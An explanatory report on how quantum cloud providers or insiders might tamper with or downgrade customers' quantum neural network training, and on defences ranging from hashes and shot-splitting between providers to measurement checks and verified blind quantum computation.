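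IBM's prepaid plans work similarly. One parameter-shift run of the example takes about 2,083 minutes, so a Premium customer with 5,200 minutes can train twice without buying more. A Flex customer with the minimum 400 minutes can complete one 245-minute SPSA run but would have to buy more time for a second. IBM's *Plans overview* also describes an on-premises plan that gives the customer a dedicated machine, so IBM would have little reason to make that customer train again.

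Customers' budgets also limit the gain from sabotage. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes a spending cap that customers can set for each machine. Once the cap is reached, Braket rejects further tasks. A customer with a $300,000 cap on Cepheus would have $41,000 left after the first parameter-shift run, far too little for another. IonQ's customers can set budgets for individual projects.

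Prepayment has a drawback, though. Once the provider has the money, it earns more by doing less work.

### Passing off a cheaper computation

*QML-PipeGuard* describes a "service downgrade", in which the provider runs something cheaper or less accurate than the customer ordered but makes sure it still passes the customer's tests. The paper compares this to lazy servers in ordinary outsourced computing, which skip work and return a plausible answer. Phalak and colleagues suggested a similar motive in 2021. They expected that less trustworthy companies might in future assign customers to poor hardware to save money, or because their machines were worse than advertised.

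The simplest version would be to run fewer shots. If a provider ran 500 shots per circuit and reported 1,000, it would save about 17 hours of machine time in the IBM example, worth up to $100,000 at pay-as-you-go prices if other customers wanted it. The statistical error of an average near zero would rise from 0.032 to 0.045. Training would be less stable, but the customer might still get a decent model.

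A reseller could save much more by switching machines. At AWS's prices, a shot on Forte costs 188 times as much as a shot on Cepheus. A reseller who sold the example as a Forte job and ran it on Cepheus would collect $28.7 million and pay $259,000. For a circuit with only four qubits, the reseller could even use a laptop and add artificial noise. The customer might then get a better model than the real quantum computer would have produced, which would violate integrity without harming availability.

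Cutting costs is a more convincing motive than induced retraining because it saves money on every job, whether or not the customer comes back for another run. A provider that cuts costs also wants the model to work, so the customer has less reason to investigate. A provider that owns its machines saves the most when they are busy, because it can sell the time freed by each skipped shot.

An experiment with human sellers suggests that giving customers less than they need is a more common temptation than overselling. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 participants trade in simple markets where only the seller knew whether the buyer needed a cheap or an expensive version. In the basic market without safeguards, sellers gave the cheap version to buyers who needed the expensive one 53% of the time, and the overcharging rate was 88%. They gave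 the expensive version to buyers who needed only the cheap one 6% of the time. This is partly because most sellers set prices that made the cheap version more profitable, so the experiment doesn't show that people dislike overselling itself.

When sellers were liable for providing a good enough version, the market achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 18% without any safeguard. Letting buyers verify which version they had received made almost no difference, contrary to the theory. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but didn't raise efficiency unless sellers were liable.

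Quantum cloud providers are currently only weakly liable to their customers. IBM doesn't count jobs that fail because of system errors towards a customer's usage, and IonQ doesn't charge for failed jobs. But a job that finishes and returns bad numbers doesn't count as failed, so the customer still pays. This gives a dishonest provider a reason to return bad results instead of reporting a failure.

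IBM's published usage formula offers a partial check on the bill. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a similar practice in repair trades, where chambers of commerce publish standard times for common jobs. A customer who orders a million shots can expect about six minutes of usage and can question a bill for ten, but can't tell from the formula whether IBM ran all the shots.

### Harming the employer, or the customer

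Phalak and colleagues also describe a rogue employee who wants to damage a trusted vendor's reputation. This person makes customers' results worse by tampering with the scheduler or sending their programs to a different machine. The harm that exposure would probably do to the vendor doesn't deter the employee, who wants the vendor to lose customers.

An employee who sabotages models to damage the vendor's reputation needs customers to blame the vendor, whereas induced retraining requires them to blame themselves. A single company with a bad QNN would probably suspect its own circuit first, so the employee would need to spoil many customers' results, which would give the vendor more evidence for finding the cause. Leaking customers' data or taking a machine offline would embarrass the vendor faster.

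Some attackers may simply want the customer's system to work badly. Upadhyay and Ghosh mention political as well as financial aims, and give critical infrastructure optimisation as an example target. A QNN that detects intrusions would be another, because someone who plans to attack the network benefits whenever the QNN misses an attack. This attacker doesn't need to make money from the cloud service and may be willing to spend a lot on getting in. Moderate damage is enough for their purpose, so they have no reason to ruin the model so badly that the customer discards it.

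### Evidence from real cases

All of these motives are inferred from incentives. Kundu and Ghosh cite no actual case. Upadhyay and Ghosh write about untrusted vendors that they expect to enter the market, and Phalak and colleagues also expect the less trustworthy companies to appear in the future.

*QML-PipeGuard* addresses whether the threat is current or speculative by arguing that IBM, IonQ and Quantinuum already sell quantum machine learning services and that the need for verification will grow with the market. It compares this to a 1994 framework for checking software components, which computer scientists developed before there were attacks to justify it. This is a reasonable argument for preparing early, but it doesn't show that any provider has cheated.

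These papers can't establish how often sabotage happens, or whether it has happened at all. A lack of known cases would be only weak reassurance, because a customer tricked by a provider into retraining would assume that the circuit just hadn't worked the first time.

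## How can a customer protect or verify outsourced training?

No single defence covers every point where someone could tamper with training. A customer can protect the labels with an ordinary computer, but checking what happened inside the quantum processor requires several providers, a trustworthy record of an earlier run, or the customer's own quantum equipment. A clean test set can reveal a bad model after training, and methods such as SS-DPA and Q-Detection try to limit the harm from wrong labels. The defences in the table try to prevent or expose tampering.

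| Defence | What it requires | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local labels and optimiser | An ordinary computer | Changed labels, settings and saved parameters | Changed circuits and results, and labels that were already wrong |
| Hashes and signatures | Ordinary software | Files that someone changed before the check | Changes after the check |
| Simulation | An ordinary computer and a small QNN | Large errors in the results | Errors no bigger than the machine's noise |
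| Reproducible compilation | A second computer | A malicious compiler | Changes after submission |
| Splitting shots | Several providers, at least one honest | Results that differ between providers | Which of two providers is wrong |
| Circuit cutting with probes | Several processors and a trusted scheduler | Processors that falsify the probes | Processors that recognise the probes |
| Measuring in several directions | A trusted earlier run | Many substituted circuits | Changed labels |
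| Trusted hardware | Special chips at the provider | Changes on the training server | Changes in the quantum processor |
| Hidden test rounds | Usually a quantum device and a quantum link | Tampering with the quantum computation | Labels that were already wrong |

### Keeping the labels and the optimiser local

A customer's simplest defence against QUID is to run the training loop on their own computer and send the provider only circuits. Nobody at the provider can then edit a label or raise the learning rate. The provider still sees the trainable angles at every step, but the customer keeps the master copy of them.

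The main drawback is time. With 700 examples in batches of 32, 30 epochs take 660 training steps. If each step is one IBM job that waits a minute in the queue, the waits total 11 hours. A session avoids most of this waiting, but IBM's Open Plan doesn't offer sessions.

The provider can still falsify circuits and results, which can have the same effect as changing labels. But this takes much more work, because the falsification has to continue throughout training, whereas an intruder may need only a few seconds of access to edit a data file.

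Disguising the labels gives little protection to a customer who has to upload them. Replacing the digits 0 to 3 with random codes wouldn't stop QUID, because the attack uses labels only to group the examples.

### Hashes, signatures and audit logs

A hash function turns a file into a short string, and changing a single label gives a completely different string. The customer can compute the hash before uploading the training file and have the training script recompute it before reading the data. A digital signature also shows who approved the file, because only the holder of the private key can produce the signature. Both take almost no computing time for a dataset of this size.

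A hash check in the training script would stop an intruder who has stolen a password and can rewrite only the data file. It wouldn't stop one who can also rewrite the script, which Braket keeps in the same storage service. An insider who controls the training server could let the check pass and then change the labels in memory. The hash wouldn't reveal this change, because it identifies only the file that the customer sent.

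*QCIVET* (Yeniaras and Karimov, 2026) points out that a service can compile and submit a circuit exactly as logged, with every hash matching, and still return a bad result because the qubits drifted or someone substituted a different circuit. QCIVET keeps a chain of records, each containing the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry alone is detectable. An attacker could still rewrite the whole chain, so the customer can also deposit hashes with an outside service. Adding a record typically takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. The log is useful evidence in a dispute, but it can't prove that a record was true when first written, so QCIVET adds measurements of the quantum output.

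### Repeating the work on a simulator

The QUID experiments all ran on simulators, so a customer with a QNN of similar size can repeat the training on their own computer. A noiseless simulator stores one complex number, usually 16 bytes, for each possible string of 0s and 1s. Twenty qubits need about 17 megabytes of memory and 30 need about 17 gigabytes, but 40 need nearly 18 terabytes.

A customer who trains on real quantum hardware can check a sample of the results with a simulator. If someone falsifies the results of 10% of the circuits in a training step, a random sample of 30 circuits has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If they falsify only 1%, the chance is 26%.

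Noise can hide small changes from this comparison. *QML-PipeGuard* found that untampered results from an IBM machine differed from a simulated reference by up to 0.21 in one job and 0.42 in the other. A customer using a simulator would therefore notice if a provider changed an average of 0.70 to −0.70, but probably not if it flipped 10% of the bits and returned 0.56.

If a QNN is too large to simulate, the customer can first train a version with fewer qubits in simulation. This can reveal faulty data or a bug in the script and give a rough idea of what accuracy to expect, but it doesn't show how the provider handled the full-size run.

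### Compiling the circuit twice

Méndez Veiga and Hänggi want to bring reproducible builds to quantum computing. In ordinary software, a build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file, so a single different bit is a warning sign. The customer could compile a circuit on two computers and compare the outputs before sending one to the provider.

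Two changes to IBM's Qiskit software have been proposed. The first is to save the software versions, settings and random seeds, so that other people can repeat the compilation. The second is to send circuits in OpenQASM, a plain-text format without random identifiers. The first change is fairly easy, but the second would probably require IBM to change its servers too. In the meantime, a customer could fix the random seed and compare the circuits instead of the packaged files.

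This adds very little work for a QNN, since the customer can compile the circuit once and then change only the angles. But if both computers have the same malicious compiler, they may produce the same malicious circuit. The method also covers only the steps before the circuit is submitted. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi leave out the provider's software that turns gates into physical control signals.

### Splitting shots between providers

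*Trustworthy and reliable computing using untrusted and unreliable quantum hardware* proposes dividing the shots for each circuit among several machines, at least one of which is honest. The customer doesn't need to know which one.

If a customer sends a share s of the shots to a vendor who flips a measured bit with probability t, the combined results have a flip probability of st. For example, if the machine is perfect, the circuit has one right answer, and the vendor flips one bit half the time (t = 1/2), the right answer is (1 − st)/(st) = (2 − s)/s times as common as the wrong one.

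| Shots on the honest machine | Combined flip probability | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 19 |

The ratio rises by 200% with an even split and by 1,800% with a 90–10 split. In simulations, Upadhyay and Ghosh measured an average rise of about 300% across their test circuits with an even split, and about 1,900% for a three-qubit circuit with a 90–10 split. Their abstract gives improvements of 30 and 190 times, which seem to be ten times too high. The paper also gives two different rises for the three-qubit circuit with an even split, 60% in one place and about 400% in another.

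The gain was much smaller for QAOA, the optimisation algorithm. Upadhyay and Ghosh ran the first 25 iterations on an honest machine and the next 25 on a tampered one, starting from the angles reached on the honest machine. With half the bits flipped, this raised the score by about 15% on average over using only the tampered machine.

A QNN customer should compare the providers' results before combining them. If one provider returns 0.70 and another flips every bit and returns −0.70, the average is zero and the signal disappears. Using only the second provider would be better than averaging, because training can adapt to a constant reversal.

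With 1,000 shots from each provider, a difference between 0.70 and 0.56 is about four times its standard error, so the customer could detect a provider flipping 10% of the bits. But honest providers' machines can differ by that much too, because some are noisier than others. With only two providers, the customer also can't tell which one is wrong. Both shifted circuits for an angle need the same split between providers, or differences in noise could give the slope the wrong sign.

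Upadhyay and Ghosh also describe an adaptive version. The customer runs 50 shots on each machine, repeats this, and then sends the remaining shots to the machine whose answers are clearer and more consistent. In a simulated ten-qubit addition, a flip probability of 0.1 was enough to make the tampered machine give a different answer each time. A vendor could defeat the test by behaving honestly for the first 100 shots. One that always flips the same bit would also pass, because its wrong answers are consistent.

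Splitting doesn't increase the number of shots, but it can change the price. For the training run that costs $259,000 on Cepheus, moving half the shots to IBM would bring the total to about $283,000. Moving that half to IonQ's Forte instead would bring it to about $14.6 million.

### Cutting circuits into pieces

A customer can also divide a large circuit into smaller ones, run them separately and combine the results on an ordinary computer, a technique called circuit cutting. *Evaluating Security Properties in the Execution of Quantum Circuits* (Bernardi, Bisicchia and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a defence using six simulated processors and three 15-qubit circuits. In these tests, malicious processors multiplied their results by a random factor between 1.5 and 2.5.

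Cutting alone gave no protection, as a single malicious processor was enough to spoil the outcome. The team therefore sent each processor probe circuits with known answers and gave it a score:

$$I = \max\!\left(0,\; 10 - 10\,\frac{|\text{expected}-\text{actual}|}{|\text{expected}|}\right).$$

(The published formula lacks the absolute values. Taken literally, it would give the highest scores to processors that exaggerate their results.)

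A trusted scheduler then favoured processors with high scores. In the proportional version, a processor's chance of getting a piece was proportional to its score I, and in the exponential version it was proportional to e^I. If one honest processor scores 10 and five malicious ones score 5 each, the honest processor gets 29% of the pieces in the proportional version and 97% in the exponential version.

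The table shows how many malicious processors each arrangement could tolerate.

| Arrangement | Custom circuit | Entangling circuit | Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional, two copies of each piece | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Exponential, two copies | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Exponential, three copies | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exponential, one copy | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Extra copies made the defence weaker, probably because the copies go to different processors. When five of the six processors are malicious, the second copy has to go to a malicious one. The defence therefore succeeded against five attackers by finding the honest processor and giving it nearly all the work. A customer could probably get much of this benefit by probing the machines without cutting the circuit.

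Bernardi and colleagues had their attackers falsify the probes as well as the real work, but an attacker who recognised the probes could answer them correctly and keep a high score. Cutting circuits also becomes slow as the number of pieces increases. If the processors can't communicate with each other, the time to combine k pieces grows as 16^k, which is 4,096 for three pieces and about a million for five. A QNN customer would have to cut and recombine every circuit in every training step.

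### Which machine ran the job?

Each quantum computer has its own pattern of errors, which can reveal whether a provider has switched machines. Priestley and Doosti (2026), in *Routing Anonymity and Identifiability of Noisy Quantum Hardware*, ran circuits through Braket on processors from Rigetti, IQM and IonQ, then trained classifiers to identify the processor from the results. The classifiers were right 87% to 90% of the time when choosing between the two superconducting machines, and 96% to 100% of the time when one machine used trapped ions.

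Priestley and Doosti mainly study how a provider could keep its choice of machine secret, but a customer can use the same method to check which machine ran its circuits. The chance of a wrong identification falls exponentially with the number of independent runs. Circuits of medium length work best, because short ones pick up too little noise to identify the machine and very long ones give almost random results on any machine.

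The customer needs genuine samples from each machine to train the classifier, and has to update those samples as the machines drift. The check also can't detect a provider that uses the right machine but runs the wrong circuit.

### QML-PipeGuard: measuring in more than one direction

QNN customers usually measure only Pauli-Z averages, which can miss a change in the circuit. *QML-PipeGuard*, by the independent researcher Esra Yeniaras, demonstrates this with an S gate, which multiplies the amplitude of state 1 by the imaginary number i:

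$$\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle \;\longmapsto\; \alpha|0\rangle+i\beta|1\rangle.$$

The probability of measuring 1 is |iβ|² = |β|², exactly as before, so the Z average stays the same. The X and Y averages depend on the relation between the two amplitudes:

$$\langle X\rangle = 2\,\mathrm{Re}(\alpha^*\beta), \qquad \langle Y\rangle = 2\,\mathrm{Im}(\alpha^*\beta).$$

The S gate multiplies α*β by i, so the new X average is minus the old Y average, and the new Y average is the old X average. A qubit with X, Y and Z averages of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 ends up with −0.2, 0.6 and 0.5.

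An S gate immediately before a Z measurement doesn't harm the customer, and Yeniaras uses it only to test the method. The same gate earlier in the circuit could do harm, because later gates can turn its phase change into a change in the Z measurement results.

To detect such changes, the customer chooses a few reference inputs and records the X, Y and Z averages of every qubit in a trusted run. Later, the customer measures the averages again and stops if any has moved by more than a tolerance ε.

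Yeniaras proves how large a movement to expect. Let δ measure how much a substitution changes the state of one qubit. It equals the length of the vector formed by the changes in the three averages:

$$\delta = \sqrt{(\Delta X)^2+(\Delta Y)^2+(\Delta Z)^2}.$$

The largest of the three changes must be at least δ/√3, because a vector with three smaller components would be shorter than δ. Ignoring shot error, a check with a tolerance of 0.15 therefore catches any substitution with δ above 0.26. Substitutions with δ below 0.15 pass, and those in between may or may not. The bound is the same for any number of qubits.

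The experiment ran in May 2026 on ibm_fez, one of IBM's 156-qubit Heron machines. The target was a two-qubit intrusion detector based on a quantum kernel, a circuit that measures how similar two data points are. Yeniaras ran it with and without an S gate on each qubit.

| Average | Change caused by the S gates | Within the tolerance of 0.15? |
|---|---|---|
| Z on both qubits jointly (weak check) | 0.001 | Yes |
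| X, first qubit | 0.381 | No |
| Y, first qubit | 0.105 | Yes |
| Z, first qubit | 0.004 | Yes |
| X, second qubit | 0.489 | No |
| Y, second qubit | 0.358 | No |
| Z, second qubit | 0.005 | Yes |

The weak check detected nothing, while the full check detected three changes well over the limit. For the second qubit, δ was 0.606, so the largest change had to be between 0.350 and 0.606.

The six averages took 2,280 shots each, or 13,680 in total. That number comes from

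$$N \ge \frac{8k\ln(2k/\eta)}{(\delta/\sqrt3-\varepsilon)^2},$$

with k = 6 averages, an allowed error rate η of 5%, and δ = 0.5 as the smallest substitution that the check should reliably catch. (If ε is smaller than the expression in brackets, ε² replaces the denominator.) In simulations with a weaker attack, the full number of shots caught the attack in all 20 trials without a false alarm. A tenth of the shots caught it 95% of the time but gave false alarms in 15% of honest runs. With a hundredth, the check rejected every run, honest or not.

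The check is fairly cheap. The job that measured both versions used about 15 seconds of machine time, worth $24 at IBM's pay-as-you-go rate. Repeating the check at each of 660 training steps would take about 9 million shots, compared with 357 million for the parameter-shift example.

### What PipeGuard can't guarantee

Drift is the biggest practical problem. Three honest measurements within one 30-second job differed by at most 0.067, but measurements from two honest jobs 31 minutes apart differed by up to 0.27. A customer with a tolerance of 0.15 would therefore have accused an honest provider. The machine itself may have changed less than this, because Yeniaras compiled the two jobs separately without fixing the physical qubits, so they may have run on different ones. The difference was mostly on one of the two qubits, which fits this explanation. Raising the tolerance to 0.27 would avoid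 the false alarm, but the guarantee would then start only at a δ of 0.47.

The customer also needs a trustworthy reference. A simulation differed too much from the real machine to serve as one, so Yeniaras recommends an earlier run on the same physical qubits, perhaps with an auditor watching. If the provider was already cheating during that run, the customer would mistake the cheating for normal behavior in later comparisons.

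Some changes affect only the correlations between qubits. For example, a Z gate on one qubit turns the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 into (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2. The X, Y and Z averages of each qubit are zero in both states, so the basic check cannot detect the change. Measuring X jointly on both qubits would reveal it, because the average of the product of the two results goes from 1 to −1. Adding one joint Z average would raise the number of shots by about half in this experiment. Adding all possible correlations would make the method unworkable at the chosen tolerance.

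Yeniaras assumes that the attacker doesn't control how the customer prepares the reference inputs. But on today's cloud services, the provider's machine prepares them as the first part of the circuit. A provider that recognised these inputs, or noticed the extra gates for measuring X and Y, could run the checks honestly and tamper with everything else.

The method doesn't detect poisoning during training. If QUID has mislabeled the training data, the provider can run the resulting circuit correctly and still pass every check.

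### Trusted hardware

If the provider has to run the training loop, it could do so in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of an ordinary processor that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The environment can also sign a statement identifying the program it loaded. The customer could check this statement before releasing the key that decrypts the training data.

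This would protect the labels and the optimiser from most insiders and close the gap that hashes leave, but the customer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and accept some extra complexity. The quantum processor would also remain outside the protected area, so the provider could still change circuits after they leave the server or falsify results before they return. *QML-PipeGuard* therefore treats trusted hardware as a complement to its own measurements.

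### Hidden test rounds

If a provider doesn't know which runs are tests, it can't behave well only during the tests. *Verifying BQP Computations on Noisy Devices with Minimal Overhead* (Leichtle, Music and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a protocol for yes-or-no questions. The protocol relies on measurement-based quantum computing, in which the machine entangles many qubits according to a graph and then measures them one by one, at angles that determine the calculation.

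1. The customer writes the calculation as a graph with an angle for each qubit, and secretly decides which rounds will be real and which will be tests.
2. In a real round, the customer prepares each qubit at a secret random angle and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider entangles the qubits that the graph connects.
4. The customer tells the provider at what angle to measure each qubit. This is the angle for the calculation plus the secret angle, and half the time the customer adds another 180°.
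5. The provider returns each result as a 0 or 1. If the customer added 180°, the customer flips the bit back.
6. In a test round, the customer surrounds some qubits, called traps, with dummy qubits in state 0 or 1. The dummies keep the traps from becoming entangled, so the customer knows what each trap should return.
7. At the end, the customer counts the test rounds in which a trap gave the wrong result. If there are too many, the customer rejects everything. Otherwise, the most common answer from the real rounds is the result.

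Suppose the calculation needs an angle of 90°, the secret angle is 135°, and the customer adds 180°. The total is 405°, which is the same as 45°. The provider sees only the 45°. All eight multiples of 45° are equally likely whatever the calculation is, so the provider learns nothing about the calculation from this angle.

To change the final answer, the provider has to corrupt a large share of the real rounds. It can't tell them from the tests, so it will corrupt many tests too. Repeating the real rounds is essential because, with 99 tests and only one real round, a provider that tampered with a single random round would have a 1% chance of changing the answer unnoticed. *Verified delegated quantum computation requires techniques beyond cut-and-choose* (2026) also argues that checking randomly chosen rounds isn't enough by itself.

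Earlier protocols rejected the result as soon as one trap failed, which would happen constantly on a noisy machine. Leichtle and colleagues allow some failures, as long as the share of failed tests stays below

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1-2p}{2-2p}.$$

Here p is the probability that an honest, noiseless round gives the wrong answer, and k is the number of different test types, which depends on the graph. With two test types and p close to zero, the limit is 25%. If the protocol stays within this limit, the chance of accepting a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

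The protocol requires the customer to have a device that can prepare single qubits and a link that can deliver them to the provider, but IBM and Braket accept only circuit descriptions. It also suits QNN training poorly, because training needs averages and the protocol returns only a majority answer. Even a final prediction can be difficult to verify. If a two-class QNN has an average output of 0.1, a single shot gives its preferred class only 55% of the time. The error probability p is then 0.45, and with two test types, the limit on failed tests drops to 4.5%.

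### Experiments with hidden tests

*Verifiable blind quantum computing with trapped ions and single photons* (Drmota, Nadlinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a small version of such a system, built in Oxford. A trapped-ion processor served as the provider, and an optical fibre connected it to a device that measured single photons, which served as the customer. Each photon was entangled with an ion, so measuring the photon put the ion into a state that only the customer knew. The provider could learn at most about 0.03 bits of information per qubit.

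Drmota and colleagues expect about 18% of tests to fail for a calculation on a two-qubit graph, below the limit of 25%. They predict that 24,000 rounds, including 14,400 tests, would reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer to one in 100,000. With three qubits, the error rate was too high for verification. The limit also falls as the graph grows, and by their formula it would be about 5.6% for ten qubits.

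A later experiment, reported by Gustiani, Leichtle and colleagues (2024) in *On-Chip Verified Quantum Computation with an Ion-Trap Quantum Processing Unit*, avoided the need for a quantum link by running the whole protocol on Quantinuum's 20-qubit H1-1 machine. It used graphs of up to 52 qubits, which was possible because the machine's physical qubits were measured and reused. But if the provider's machine prepares the secret states, it must be given a description of them, so the approach seems better suited to finding errors in an honest provider's machine than to catching a dishonest provider.

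Newer protocols work with ordinary circuits, which are closer to how customers write QNNs. *Composable Verification in the Circuit-Model via Magic-Blindness* (2026) also mixes real and test rounds in a secret order, rejects the result if too many tests fail, and takes a majority vote over the real rounds. *Noise-Robustness for Delegated Quantum Computation in the Circuit Model* (2025) notes that the vote is necessary even with an honest provider, because noise alone can spoil some of them.

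### Verification with an ordinary computer

In 2018, the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev showed that a customer without any quantum equipment can verify a quantum computation. The method assumes that a cryptographic problem is too hard for even the provider's quantum computer to solve. The provider has to carry out cryptographic operations on its qubits, which requires far larger circuits than a small QNN does.

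Protocols of this kind usually convince only the customer, who holds a secret key for checking the proof. In a dispute over a ruined training run, an auditor or a court might want to check the proof too, but if the customer published the key too early, the provider could use it to forge one. Abadi (2026), in *How can we trust the output of quantum cloud computers?*, describes a solution he developed with two colleagues. The customer locks the key in a puzzle that takes a known minimum time to solve. The provider must publish a time-stamped proof before that time has passed. Afterwards, anyone can solve the puzzle and use the key to check the proof.

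The team tested the scheme on circuits simulated through Braket. One circuit, a quantum algorithm for solving a system of 16 linear equations, took about 90 seconds. The customer's computer needed only 0.05 milliseconds to create the puzzle. That figure excludes the setup and the provider's work in producing the proof, which is likely to be the most demanding part on a real quantum computer.
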